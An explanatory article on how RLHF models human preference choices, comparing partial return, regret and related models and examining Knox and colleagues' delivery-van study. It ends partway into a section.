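# Testing models of how people give preferences: predictive fit and policy quality

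## What a human response model is and how one can be tested

A human response model is an assumed probability for each answer a person might give to a question about their preferences, depending on what that person wants. Researchers need one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods in which a program learns its goal from people's judgements instead of from a formula that an engineer wrote. Usually a person picks the better of two things, such as two short clips of a robot's behaviour or two answers from a chatbot. That choice is evidence about what the person wants only under some assumption about how people's wants affect their choices, and the response model is a mathematical version of that assumption.

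The method exists because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a function of the robot's sensors that measures how well the egg is scrambled. Contractors instead compared clips one to two seconds long. They took three to five seconds to answer on average, and each experiment with human feedback needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Researchers still use the same basic method, for instance in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its use in training language models.

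### States, rewards and policies

The vocabulary comes from the study of sequential decisions, and a delivery van on a grid of road cells can illustrate it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) built such a grid for the experiments in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and the numbers below follow the grid's rules.

The state is the situation the agent is in, here the cell where the van stands. An action is something the agent can do in that state: the van can move one cell in any of the four compass directions. A reward is a number attached to each step. An ordinary road cell costs the van 1, and arriving at the destination pays 50 and ends the episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from some starting point onwards, so a van that stands three moves from the destination and drives straight there collects −1, −1 and +50, a return of 48. (Many tasks also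 discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step. This one does not.)

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one whose expected return is the highest possible from every state. The optimal value of a state is the expected return from starting there and acting optimally. It is 48 for the cell three moves away and 47 for a cell four moves away. If the van starts three moves out and first drives one cell in the wrong direction, the highest return it can still get is 46, because it loses 1 on that move and reaches a cell whose optimal value is 47.

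In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the program searches for a good policy. In preference learning, researchers instead assume that the person giving preferences has a reward function, called the ground-truth reward, and the program has to infer it from the person's choices.

### From choices to behaviour

First, a person compares two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour such as two or three moves of the van. The person marks one as better or calls them equal. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the person could also mark the pair as incomparable, in which case the system dropped it.

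Next, the response model takes any candidate reward function and any pair of segments, and gives the probability that a person with that reward function would prefer the first segment to the second. A program then adjusts a reward function, often a neural network, until the choices that people made are as probable as possible under the response model. The result is the reward model. Last, a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high return according to the reward model.

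The stages can run at the same time. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of the policy's new behaviour as it was produced, and used their answers to keep updating the reward model while the policy was training on it.

### The logistic choice rule

Most of the response models in this literature have the same outer form. Each segment gets a score f, calculated from the reward function, and the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B is

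P(A over B) = exp f(A) / [exp f(A) + exp f(B)]

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp f(A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[f(B) − f(A)])

which is the logistic function of the difference f(A) − f(B). Only the difference matters. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, with a lead of 1 it is 0.73, and with a lead of 3 it is 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

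The rule has several names. Machine learning researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). For choices between two options, it is the Bradley-Terry model, which economists know as the binary logit. One can derive the rule by assuming that a person perceives each option's score with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic rule (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Other error distributions give other rules. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the logistic rule is useful because it yields a workable likelihood, and using it does not imply that human values are literally logistic.

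Researchers sometimes multiply the scores by a rationality coefficient. At zero the person answers at random, and as the coefficient grows the person gets closer to always picking the option with the higher score. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the coefficient, so researchers cannot tell from choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. They usually fix the coefficient at 1, so the size of the rewards reflects both how careful the person is and how strong the preferences are.

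Under the bare rule, if A leads by 10, the probability that a person picks B is about 1 in 22,000, but people surely press the wrong key more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so that no answer has a probability below 5%. This assumption is part of a response model because it changes how people are assumed to answer without changing what they are assumed to want.

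### The cross-entropy loss

Fitting a reward function requires a measure of how badly a candidate explains the choices. The standard measure is the cross-entropy loss. For a single choice, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the response model gave to the answer the person picked. If that probability was 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. A model that always gives two answers equal probability has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, on every question.

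| Lead of A over B | Predicted probability of A | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

For a whole set of choices the loss is

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P(A over B) + μ₂ ln P(B over A) ]

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The weights μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer: 1 and 0 if the person chose A, 0 and 1 if the person chose B, and a half each for "no preference". Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the likelihood, the product of the probabilities of all the answers. Researchers usually report the mean per choice, which lets them compare datasets of different sizes.

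The loss penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose a model gives probability 0.8 to the option it favours in every pair. If people choose that option four times out of five, the mean loss is 0.50, well below the loss from guessing at 0.5 for each option. If they choose it only two times out of three, the mean loss is about 0.69, barely better than guessing, although the model is right most of the time. Counting correct predictions would not reveal this overconfidence.

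### Response model and reward model

A response model describes how a person with given wants will answer, and a reward model is an estimate of those wants. Researchers choose the form of the response model before fitting, which then produces the reward model. The two names are easy to confuse, especially since many papers call the response model a "preference model" and Kaufmann and colleagues call it a "human feedback model".

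The loss formula needs a response model because it contains the term P(A over B), which a reward function alone does not determine. Knox and colleagues write that the loss is "under-specified until" someone defines the preference probability. In the van example, two segments both start three moves from the destination and collect −2, but the van drives two cells towards the destination in the first and two cells away in the second. Suppose a person picks the first. With the same reward function and the same choice, the loss depends on how the response model scores the segments. If it scores them by the rewards within them (their partial return), the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores them by how far the decisions fall short of optimal ones (their regret), the first segment scores 4 higher, the probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02.

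The program can learn different reward models from the same answers, depending on which rule it uses. Under the regret rule, a reward of −1 per cell already explains the choice very well, so changing it would barely reduce the loss. Under the partial return rule, the same reward does not explain the choice at all, and the program can reduce the loss only by changing it, for example by making cells near the destination more rewarding than distant ones.

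*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) points out that learning from demonstrations or from "good" and "bad" ratings, like learning from comparisons, requires a model of how people give feedback, and that current methods suffer considerably when the model's assumptions fail. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats the logistic rule as a hypothesis that the learner keeps throughout, and examines what happens if people's answers reflect only the evidence they attended to. For example, someone who overlooks a roadblock in a clip may pick the worse clip even though they want the same thing as someone who noticed it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling many people's answers does not yield a neutral "human preference," because the resulting score depends partly on whom the researchers sampled and which response model they assumed.

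### Three questions to put to a response model

Researchers can't directly observe a person's ground-truth reward. A good fit to the data is therefore weak evidence for a response model by itself, because a flexible reward model can compensate for a wrong response model. Researchers have found three more informative ways to test a response model.

To test whether a response model predicts people's choices, researchers set some of the choices aside, fit any unknown parameters to the rest, and calculate the mean loss on the held-out choices. The test is cleanest when they already know the reward function. Knox and colleagues taught their subjects the rewards of the delivery task, expressed in dollars, before asking for any preferences. To the extent that the subjects adopted these rewards as their own, only the response model was in doubt.

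Researchers can test whether learning would work if people followed a response model by replacing the human with a program. This simulated labeller has a reward function that the researchers wrote, which the learner cannot see, and it answers comparisons according to the chosen response model. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can check how close the learner came and how many comparisons it needed. They can also make the labeller follow one response model while the learner assumes another. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) does this with two labellers, one that judges uncertain outcomes by their average and one that is sensitive to risk, and trains learners under each assumption. The test involves no people, so it measures only how useful a response model would be if people followed it.

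To test whether a response model leads to good behaviour, researchers run the whole pipeline on real human choices and judge the resulting policy. If the task has a known reward function, they measure the policy's return. If it has none, people have to watch the behaviour and say whether it is what they wanted, as Christiano and colleagues did for goals they could state only in words, such as a backflip. This test comes closest to measuring what a user cares about, but the result also depends on the reward model, the amount of data and the learning algorithm, so a bad policy does not by itself show that the response model is wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a reward model learns from comparisons but is then used to train an agent, and that this mismatch may produce suboptimal policies.

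The three questions can have different answers for the same response model. For example, the partial return model tends to work well in practice although it describes people's choices poorly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) set out to explain this mismatch in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*.

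## The rival models of how people compare two behaviours

Most rival response models for behaviour keep the logistic choice rule and change only its input, a score f called the segment statistic. This is the quantity people supposedly compare when they watch two clips, so each choice of statistic is a different assumption about how people judge them.

A segment of T steps starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T. At step t the agent is in state s_t, takes action a_t and receives reward r_t. V\*(s) is the optimal value of state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage of an action is A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The rewards, V\*, Q\* and A\* all depend on the person's reward function.

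### Partial return

The simplest statistic is the sum of the rewards within the segment:

f = Σ r_t

This formula assumes that a person judges a clip by adding up the rewards during it, and ignores where the agent started and where it is heading. Christiano and colleagues popularised this model, and it remains in use. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* still scores a clip by adding up the predicted rewards at each step. Part of the model's appeal is that it is easy to calculate, because a program only has to add up the reward model's outputs and needs no information about what good behaviour would look like.

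The partial return model can make implausible predictions when rewards arrive late. In chess, a player whose only goal is to win gets no reward until the game ends, so every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of zero. The model therefore predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either of two such clips, even if one contains a terrible blunder. Knox and colleagues give a starker example with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape, which reduces its reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, so the model predicts that people will tend to prefer it.

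### Regret

Knox and colleagues proposed regret as an alternative. If the result of every action is certain, the regret of a single step is the optimal value before the step, minus the reward collected and the optimal value afterwards:

regret of step t = V\*(s_t) − [r_t + V\*(s_{t+1})]

When one adds up the steps of a segment, the values of the states in between cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(s₀) − [Σ r_t + V\*(s_T)]

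Lower regret is better, so the score is f = −regret. The person is now more like a driving examiner, who knows the best route and deducts points for every departure from it.

The table works out the regret of the two van segments from the previous section, which both start three moves from the destination.

| Segment | Step | Value before | Reward | Value after | Regret of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
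| Towards the destination | 1 | 48 | −1 | 49 | 0 |
| Towards the destination | 2 | 49 | −1 | 50 | 0 |
| Away from the destination | 1 | 48 | −1 | 47 | 2 |
| Away from the destination | 2 | 47 | −1 | 46 | 2 |

Each wrong move has a regret of 2 because the van incurs a penalty for the move itself and another for the move needed to undo it. The segment that heads away therefore has a regret of 4 and the other a regret of 0, so the regret model gave the better segment a probability of 0.98. The partial return model gave it 0.5 because both segments have a partial return of −2. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues use a pair of segments with these same partial returns and regrets, and suspect that most readers would prefer the one with lower regret.

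The regret model demands more of the person, who has to recognise optimal behaviour on sight. This is plausible for a van on a small grid but much less so for a chess position the person does not understand. The model also requires more computation, because optimal values depend on the reward function. In principle, the program has to solve the whole task again every time it adjusts its estimate of the rewards. Knox and colleagues used an approximation to avoid this.

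### Judging decisions or judging outcomes

The formula above needs a correction when chance plays a part, because it would blame an agent for bad luck and credit it for good luck. Knox and colleagues remove the luck by comparing the value of the state with the expected return of the action, whatever the action happened to lead to:

regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)] = −Σ A\*(s_t, a_t)

Under this definition, an optimal segment always has zero regret, even if its outcome is bad, and a suboptimal segment always has positive regret.

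The uncorrected formula describes a different kind of person, one who judges by outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat it as a model in its own right and call its statistic the change in expected return:

f = [Σ r_t + V\*(s_T)] − V\*(s₀)

This is the change in the agent's prospects over the segment, plus the rewards along the way. It equals the luck in the segment minus the regret, where luck is how much better or worse the actions turned out than could have been expected.

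For example, suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. If rewards are measured in dollars and no other rewards follow, buying the ticket has an expected return of −1 and keeping the money has an expected return of 0, so keeping the money is optimal.

| Segment | Regret | Luck | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
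| Buy a ticket and lose | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Buy a ticket and win | 1 | 999 | 998 |

Someone who follows the regret model is indifferent between the winning ticket and the losing one, since the decision was the same, and prefers keeping the money to either ticket with probability 0.73. Someone who follows the change-in-expected-return model picks the winning ticket almost every time. So does someone who follows the partial return model, because luck here affects only the reward within the segment.

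Luck can also put the van in a better position. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add tunnels to the grid, and a van that enters one comes out of another at random. Coming out at the exit with a sheep on it subtracts 50 from the return and ends the episode. If the van enters a tunnel and comes out next to the destination, it has not yet collected the reward for arriving, so its partial return looks ordinary. Its change in expected return is high because the end state is valuable, while its regret depends only on whether entering the tunnel was a good decision.

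Which model describes people more realistically probably depends on the circumstances. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge.

### Expected return and the logistic-linear model

A person might care where the agent ends up but forget to ask where it started. Knox and colleagues thought this plausible enough to test, and the statistic for it is the expected return:

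f = Σ r_t + V\*(s_T)

The expected return model favours behaviour that starts from a better position. Suppose one van starts two moves from the destination, drives one cell away and comes back. Another starts eight moves out and drives two cells straight towards the destination. Both collect a total reward of −2, so the partial return model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The first van ends where the optimal value is 49, for an expected return of 47, and the second ends where it is 45, for an expected return of 43. The expected return model therefore gives the first van a probability of 0.98, although it wasted both its moves. The first van's regret is 2 and the second's is 0, so the regret model gives the second van a probability of 0.88.

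Knox and colleagues also let the data decide how much each ingredient counts. Their logistic-linear model puts separate weights on the start value, the partial return and the end value:

f = w₁V\*(s₀) + w₂Σ r_t + w₃V\*(s_T)

Particular weights turn it into the simpler models.

| Model | Start value, w₁ | Partial return, w₂ | End value, w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
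| Change in expected return, or regret if nothing is random | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying a whole row by a positive constant keeps the same model and changes only how consistently people are assumed to choose. Weights between the rows describe people who fall between the models, such as someone who only partly allows for a head start. The model does not contain regret for tasks with random transitions, because the start value, partial return and end value are not enough to work out how much of the result was luck.

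A model that includes another as a special case can always fit the same data at least as well, so the two can be compared fairly only on choices that weren't used to fit them.

### When the models coincide

If nothing in the task is random, regret and change in expected return give identical predictions for every pair of segments. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a deterministic task, so we cannot use those preferences to tell whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

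Regret and partial return also coincide if, in addition, both segments start in the same state and end the task. The start values cancel in the comparison, and the end values are zero because no reward can follow. Suppose two vans leave the same depot, five moves from the destination. One arrives in five moves and the other in seven, for returns of 46 and 44. The optimal route is worth 46, so their regrets are 0 and 2, and the first van is ahead by 2 on both measures. The two measures can differ when outcomes are random. The lottery segments all start in the same state and end the task, but regret ranks them differently from partial return.

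The models also agree in other cases because the same terms cancel. Expected return and change in expected return give the same predictions whenever two segments share a start state. If the segments also share an end state, partial return gives those predictions too. A dataset of complete attempts at a deterministic task, all from the same starting point, therefore cannot distinguish between these models, however large it is. To distinguish between them, researchers need clips from the middle of the behaviour that start or end in different states.

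Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that partial return and regret are both sums over steps of some function g. If g is the reward, the sum is the partial return, and if g is the optimal advantage, the sum is the negated regret. A program that fits g freely to people's choices therefore performs the same calculation in both cases, and the researchers' assumption determines only whether they interpret g as the reward or the optimal advantage.

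### People with mistaken or modest expectations

Regret, expected return and change in expected return all use V\*, the value under perfect play with full knowledge of the task. Real people have their own expectations. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace V\* with V, the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong:

f = Σ r_t + V(s_T)

They call this the bootstrapped return. If V is zero everywhere, the model becomes partial return, and if V equals V\*, it becomes expected return.

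Their example is a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly, with a small penalty for each step. Clip A has a total penalty of 1 and shows the robot moving towards the left edge of a grid. Clip B has a total penalty of 2 and shows it moving the other way. Partial return predicts that people will tend to pick A. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end would pick B, but someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would pick A. If a person picks A because they wrongly believe the grid wraps around, a program that assumes regret and uses the real map has to infer that they find something at the left edge rewarding. A program that assumes bootstrapped return can instead assign a high V to the left edge and keep the reward at the treasure.

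Choices between clips can distinguish r from V because r counts at every step and V only at the last state. Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this under three assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over endless futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The third is that, in the person's imagination, the end of a clip has only a passing effect on the long run. This third assumption fails if the person imagines that one clip leads to permanent damage and another to a safe routine. Under all three assumptions, some pair of r and V reproduces the person's preferences between clips, and the r in any such pair ranks endless futures as the person would.

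The model's advantage is that it separates goals from means. A chess player may often pick clips in which the opponent loses a queen, but only because this helps the player win, and a program should not learn that capturing queens is the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same choice rule and calls the two parts of the score realised and anticipated rewards. A weakness is that the formula, like expected return, has no term for the start state, so it cannot describe someone who allows for a head start.

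Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, are concerned with what people believe about the agent's abilities. A car can drive to its destination along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one. The regret model assumes that people have the perfect driver in mind. The belief-based model instead uses the advantage under π_belief, the policy that the labeller imagines the agent will follow after training:

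f = Σ A^π_belief(s_t, a_t)

Here A^π_belief(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the imagined policy, minus the expected return from following that policy from s. If the labeller imagines an optimal agent, the model becomes the regret model. Otherwise a step's score can be positive, because an action can be better than the labeller expected of the agent.

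Two labellers who want the same outcome can prefer different actions because they expect different things of the agent. Suppose that, in an environment with no randomness, a safe action leads to a return of 0. A risky action leads to a junction where the agent can turn one way for +10 or the other way for −10, and the clip stops at the junction. A labeller who assumes the agent is optimal values the risky action at 10 and prefers it. A labeller who expects the agent to turn the wrong way three times out of four values it at −5 and prefers the safe action. Dandekar and colleagues report from a human study that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect their preferences.

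The bootstrapped return could partly account for this labeller too, since V can be low for any state from which the person expects the agent to blunder. The learning problem differs, though, because Marklund and Van Roy want a program to recover both V and the rewards from the choices, whereas Dandekar and colleagues are more interested in which beliefs labellers should hold.

### Moments that count for more than others

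In all the models so far, a reward depends only on the current step, and every step counts equally. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop both assumptions:

f = Σ w_t r̂_t

The reward r̂_t can depend on everything in the segment up to step t, so it is non-Markovian, meaning that the current state and action alone do not determine it. The weight w_t can depend on the whole segment, including steps after t.

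Kim and colleagues argue that people watch a clip in order, so an early event can affect how they judge later ones, and that people are very sensitive to remarkable moments. They cite an eye-tracking study of video game players, who needed more time and more eye movements in situations that could lead to a large reward or penalty. Suppose a robot carries a cup for five steps and spills some coffee on the third, for rewards of 1, 1, −3, 1 and 1. The partial return is 1, slightly better than the 0 for a clip in which the robot stands still. If the spill counts three times as much as the other steps, the score drops to −5, well below the idle robot's.

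If all the weights are 1 and each reward depends only on the current state and action, the formula reduces to partial return. In practice, a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, learns both the rewards and the weights from people's choices. Its weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. When the weights are equal and the clips are the same length, this average ranks the clips in the same order as the sum would. Once the network has been fitted, the reinforcement learning algorithm discards the weights and uses r̂_t as its reward.

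A network that can give any moment any weight could fit many kinds of people, so a good fit is weaker evidence of why they chose as they did than it would be for the regret model. The regret model is based on a specific assumption about what people compare, which data could contradict.

Simpler models also weight steps unevenly. With discounting, a reward t steps into the segment counts γᵗ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later steps matter less. Knox and colleagues are wary of assuming a γ below 1 for people, because psychologists and economists have found that people typically do not discount at a constant rate. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, includes a short-sighted teacher who remembers the end of a segment best and gives later steps more weight.

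### Noise and ties

A segment statistic determines which of two clips scores higher. A separate assumption about noise determines how often people pick the lower-scoring clip, and researchers can combine any statistic with any kind of noise.

Researchers usually adjust the noise by dividing the scores by a temperature, the inverse of the rationality coefficient. For the two van segments, the regret model gives the better one a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 4. The partial return model gives it 0.5 at every temperature because its two scores are equal, so changing the noise cannot make the model account for the difference people respond to.

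Knox and colleagues mention that changing the temperature is not the same as rescaling the rewards when the loss contains other terms, such as a penalty for large rewards. Rescaling then changes the penalty as well as the choice probabilities, while changing the temperature affects only the choice probabilities.

The constant chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed is a separate kind of noise, which does not shrink as the gap between two clips grows. If c is that chance, the probability becomes

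P′(A over B) = (1 − c) P(A over B) + c/2

For the van segments, Christiano and colleagues' value of 0.1 lowers the regret model's probability from 0.98 to 0.93. If a person picks the segment that heads away, the loss is then 2.7 instead of 4.0, so a single careless answer has much less influence on the fitted rewards. Knox and colleagues note that Christiano and colleagues did not explain the figure of 0.1, and they also tried estimating c from the data. *B-Pref* instead flips the teacher's answer with a fixed probability. The two assumptions are equivalent, since a 10% chance of a random answer amounts to a 5% chance of a flipped one.

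None of these models allows for ties. The logistic rule divides all the probability between A and B, leaving none for the answer that they are equal, which people regularly give. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment, so the lowest possible loss on one is 0.69, when the model predicts exactly 0.5, and the loss is much higher when the model predicts a probability near 0 or 1. If a person called the two van segments equal, the loss would be 0.69 for partial return and about 2.0 for regret. A dataset with many ties therefore has a higher minimum loss under every model, and gives an advantage to models that often predict close to 0.5.

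People can also decline to choose without answering "same". Knox and colleagues offered their subjects a separate "can't tell" button and left those responses out of the analysis. One of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref* skips a question if neither clip collects enough reward. In both cases, the learner fits its response model only to the questions that the person or program answered.

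## Testing by held-out likelihood on human choices

The clearest example of this test is the delivery-task study that Knox and colleagues published in 2022. The subjects knew the reward function, so the researchers could put it into each response model and calculate the probability it gave to their answers. The regret model predicted the answers better than the partial return model. The difference per answer is modest, and its size depends on which pairs the subjects saw and whose answers the researchers kept.

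### Collecting choices under a known reward

The task uses a single map of 10 by 10 cells. Driving onto brick costs 2 instead of the usual 1, a roadblock costs an extra 1, and hitting a sheep costs 50 and ends the episode. A coin adds 1, which at best cancels the cost of the road, so the van cannot make money by circling. From every cell, the best plan is to reach the destination. Knox and colleagues wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route to be hard to find from most cells. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour.

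The subjects came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars and described the goal as the best financial outcome for the van. Between instructions, the subjects drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two concepts, then finished with two episodes on the real map. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long, and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

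The researchers then used a survey to check whether the 143 subjects had understood the rules, and removed all answers from the 58 who scored too low. They also removed all answers from another 35 who had at least once preferred a segment in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it does not. The remaining 50 subjects gave 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs.

### Fitting only the scale

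The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could compute the optimal value of every cell and the partial return and regret of every segment. The only remaining unknown was how consistently people choose, so each model had one number to fit, a scale k that multiplies the difference between the two scores and acts as the rationality coefficient.

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant does not change which policies are optimal, so a test that fixed k in advance would not separate what people compare from how noisy their choices are.

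Of the two van segments from earlier, the one that heads towards the destination leads by 4 on regret. Suppose 80% of people pick it. With k = 1, the regret model predicts 0.98. Its mean loss is 0.82, worse than the 0.69 from guessing, because it gives a probability of only 0.02 to the choice that 20% of people make. With k = 0.35, it predicts 0.80 and the loss drops to 0.50.

Knox and colleagues used 10-fold cross-validation to avoid scoring a model on the answers that set its scale. They divided the answers into ten parts of about 181, fitted k to nine of them, calculated the loss on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They tested the logistic-linear model the same way, fitting its three weights instead of k.

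| Model | Numbers fitted | Mean held-out loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing 0.5 every time | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 1 | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 1 | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Logistic-linear | 3 | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The last column is exp(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the answers people picked. (For a "same" answer, it combines the probabilities of both segments.)

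### How large the differences are

The small difference between 0.54 and 0.56 adds up over the dataset. The regret model's loss is lower than the partial return model's by 0.047 per answer, which comes to about 85 nats over 1,812 answers (nats are the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Since exp(85) is about 10³⁷, the regret model makes the full set of answers about 10³⁷ times as probable as the partial return model does. The logistic-linear model is ahead of regret by another 45 nats.

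These totals overstate the certainty because they are calculated as if the 1,812 answers were independent. The answers came from 50 people, who gave about 36 each, and one person's answers probably resemble each other. Spread over 50 people, 85 nats is 1.7 nats per person, so an average subject's answers are between five and six times as probable under regret as under partial return, which is moderate evidence about any one person. The same total could arise if a minority followed regret closely and the rest showed no clear tendency. Counting the subjects each model predicted better would help to show whether this happened.

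"Same" answers also raise the lowest possible mean loss, because the loss on a tie cannot be below 0.693. If a fifth of the answers were "same", a model that predicted all the others perfectly would still have a mean loss of at least 0.139.

Knox and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on the logistic rule or on k. They took only pairs with the same difference in partial return, for which the partial return model must make the same prediction. If that model were right, nothing else about the segments should affect people's choices. But the choices still correlated with how much the value of the van's position had changed over each segment. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test, with p < 0.0001. This is good evidence that partial return leaves something out, whether or not regret is the right replacement.

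### What the fitted weights suggest about people

The weights of the logistic-linear model, averaged over the ten folds, were −0.18 for the start value, 0.34 for the partial return and 0.32 for the end value. Rescaling them so that the largest is 1 makes them comparable with the weights that the simpler models assume.

| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
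| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The subjects cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about the money it made on the way. They also took into account where it started, but gave this only about half the weight it has in the regret model.

In the earlier example, one van started two moves from the destination and wasted both its moves, while a second started eight moves away and drove two cells straight towards it. With k = 1, the regret model gives the second van a 0.88 probability of being preferred, while the expected return model gives the first van 0.98. The fitted weights give the first van 0.55, so people like these subjects would be almost evenly split, because the first van's head start roughly makes up for the second van's better driving.

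As Knox and colleagues point out, the fitted weights are closer to regret than to partial return. But the start weight of −0.53 is about halfway between regret and expected return, and their table of losses does not include expected return. We cannot tell from the weights alone which of these two would have predicted the answers better. The weights are evidence against any model that ignores the start state, including Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, at least if the subjects' value estimates were close to the optimal values.

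A weight of about a half could describe two different populations. Everyone might make half the proper allowance for a head start, or half the people might make the full allowance and the other half none. A single model fitted to everyone's answers cannot distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to learn a particular person's rewards.

The researchers added a constant chance of a random answer to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done. The researchers were surprised that this changed none of the losses at three decimal places.

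### Which pairs the subjects saw

Knox and colleagues listed every possible three-move segment on the map, rather than taking segments from a van's ordinary behaviour, and paired them all, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They chose particular combinations of two differences between the paired segments, in partial return and in the change of state value, and sampled pairs at each combination. They deliberately included many combinations for which regret and partial return favour different segments.

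This is a sensible way to find out which model is better, since pairs on which the models agree do little to distinguish them. But it also makes the gap of 0.047 partly a product of the design. Suppose the regret model's loss is lower by 0.10 on pairs where the models favour different segments and the same everywhere else. The overall gap is then 0.05 if half the pairs are of this kind, but only 0.005 if one in twenty is. Someone who collects comparisons of a robot's everyday movements could therefore find that the two models predict almost equally well, even if people compare segments in the same way as in the delivery task.

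About a fifth of the answers came from a second round of data collection, meant to help the partial return model learn a reward function. The rewards it learned after the first round had led to very poor driving, and the researchers suspected that the data lacked the kinds of pairs it needed. They added pairs in which one segment ends the task and the other does not, and pairs in which both end it but at different moves. The likelihood test included these 375 answers, and the published losses combine both rounds, so we can't tell whether the ranking is equally clear in each.

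### Whose answers counted

The final dataset includes 35% of the participants. Removing subjects who misunderstood the rules is reasonable, because the test assumes that people judge by the rewards they learned. It is harder to judge the removal of the 35 subjects who had passed the survey but at some point preferred hitting a sheep. They may have been careless or confused, but the researchers removed them because of their answers, which are what the models are supposed to predict.

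Both models predict that people will almost never choose a segment in which the van hits a sheep, so removing these subjects lowers both models' loss, but it probably helps the regret model more. Suppose two vans start five moves from the destination. One drives three cells towards it. The other hits a sheep on its third move, for a partial return of −52. The first segment is better by 49 on partial return and by 98 on regret, because regret also counts the delivery that the second van can no longer make. With k = 0.3, which is close to the fitted weights, a person who chooses the second segment adds about 15 nats to the partial return model's loss and 29 to the regret model's. At that scale, six such answers would erase the regret model's lead of 85 nats, and the removed subjects gave at least 35 such answers.

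Regret might still have won with those subjects included, because both models would have settled on a smaller k and the many other answers from the same people would have counted too. A constant chance of a random answer would also have limited the effect of each mistake. If that chance is 10%, no single answer can lower either model's log-likelihood by more than 3 nats. Still, the example shows that this filter could affect the size of the gap, and perhaps even the ranking. It also suggests why the constant made no difference in the published results. The constant is meant to account for blatant mistakes, and the filter had already removed the people known to have made them.

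### What the researchers held out

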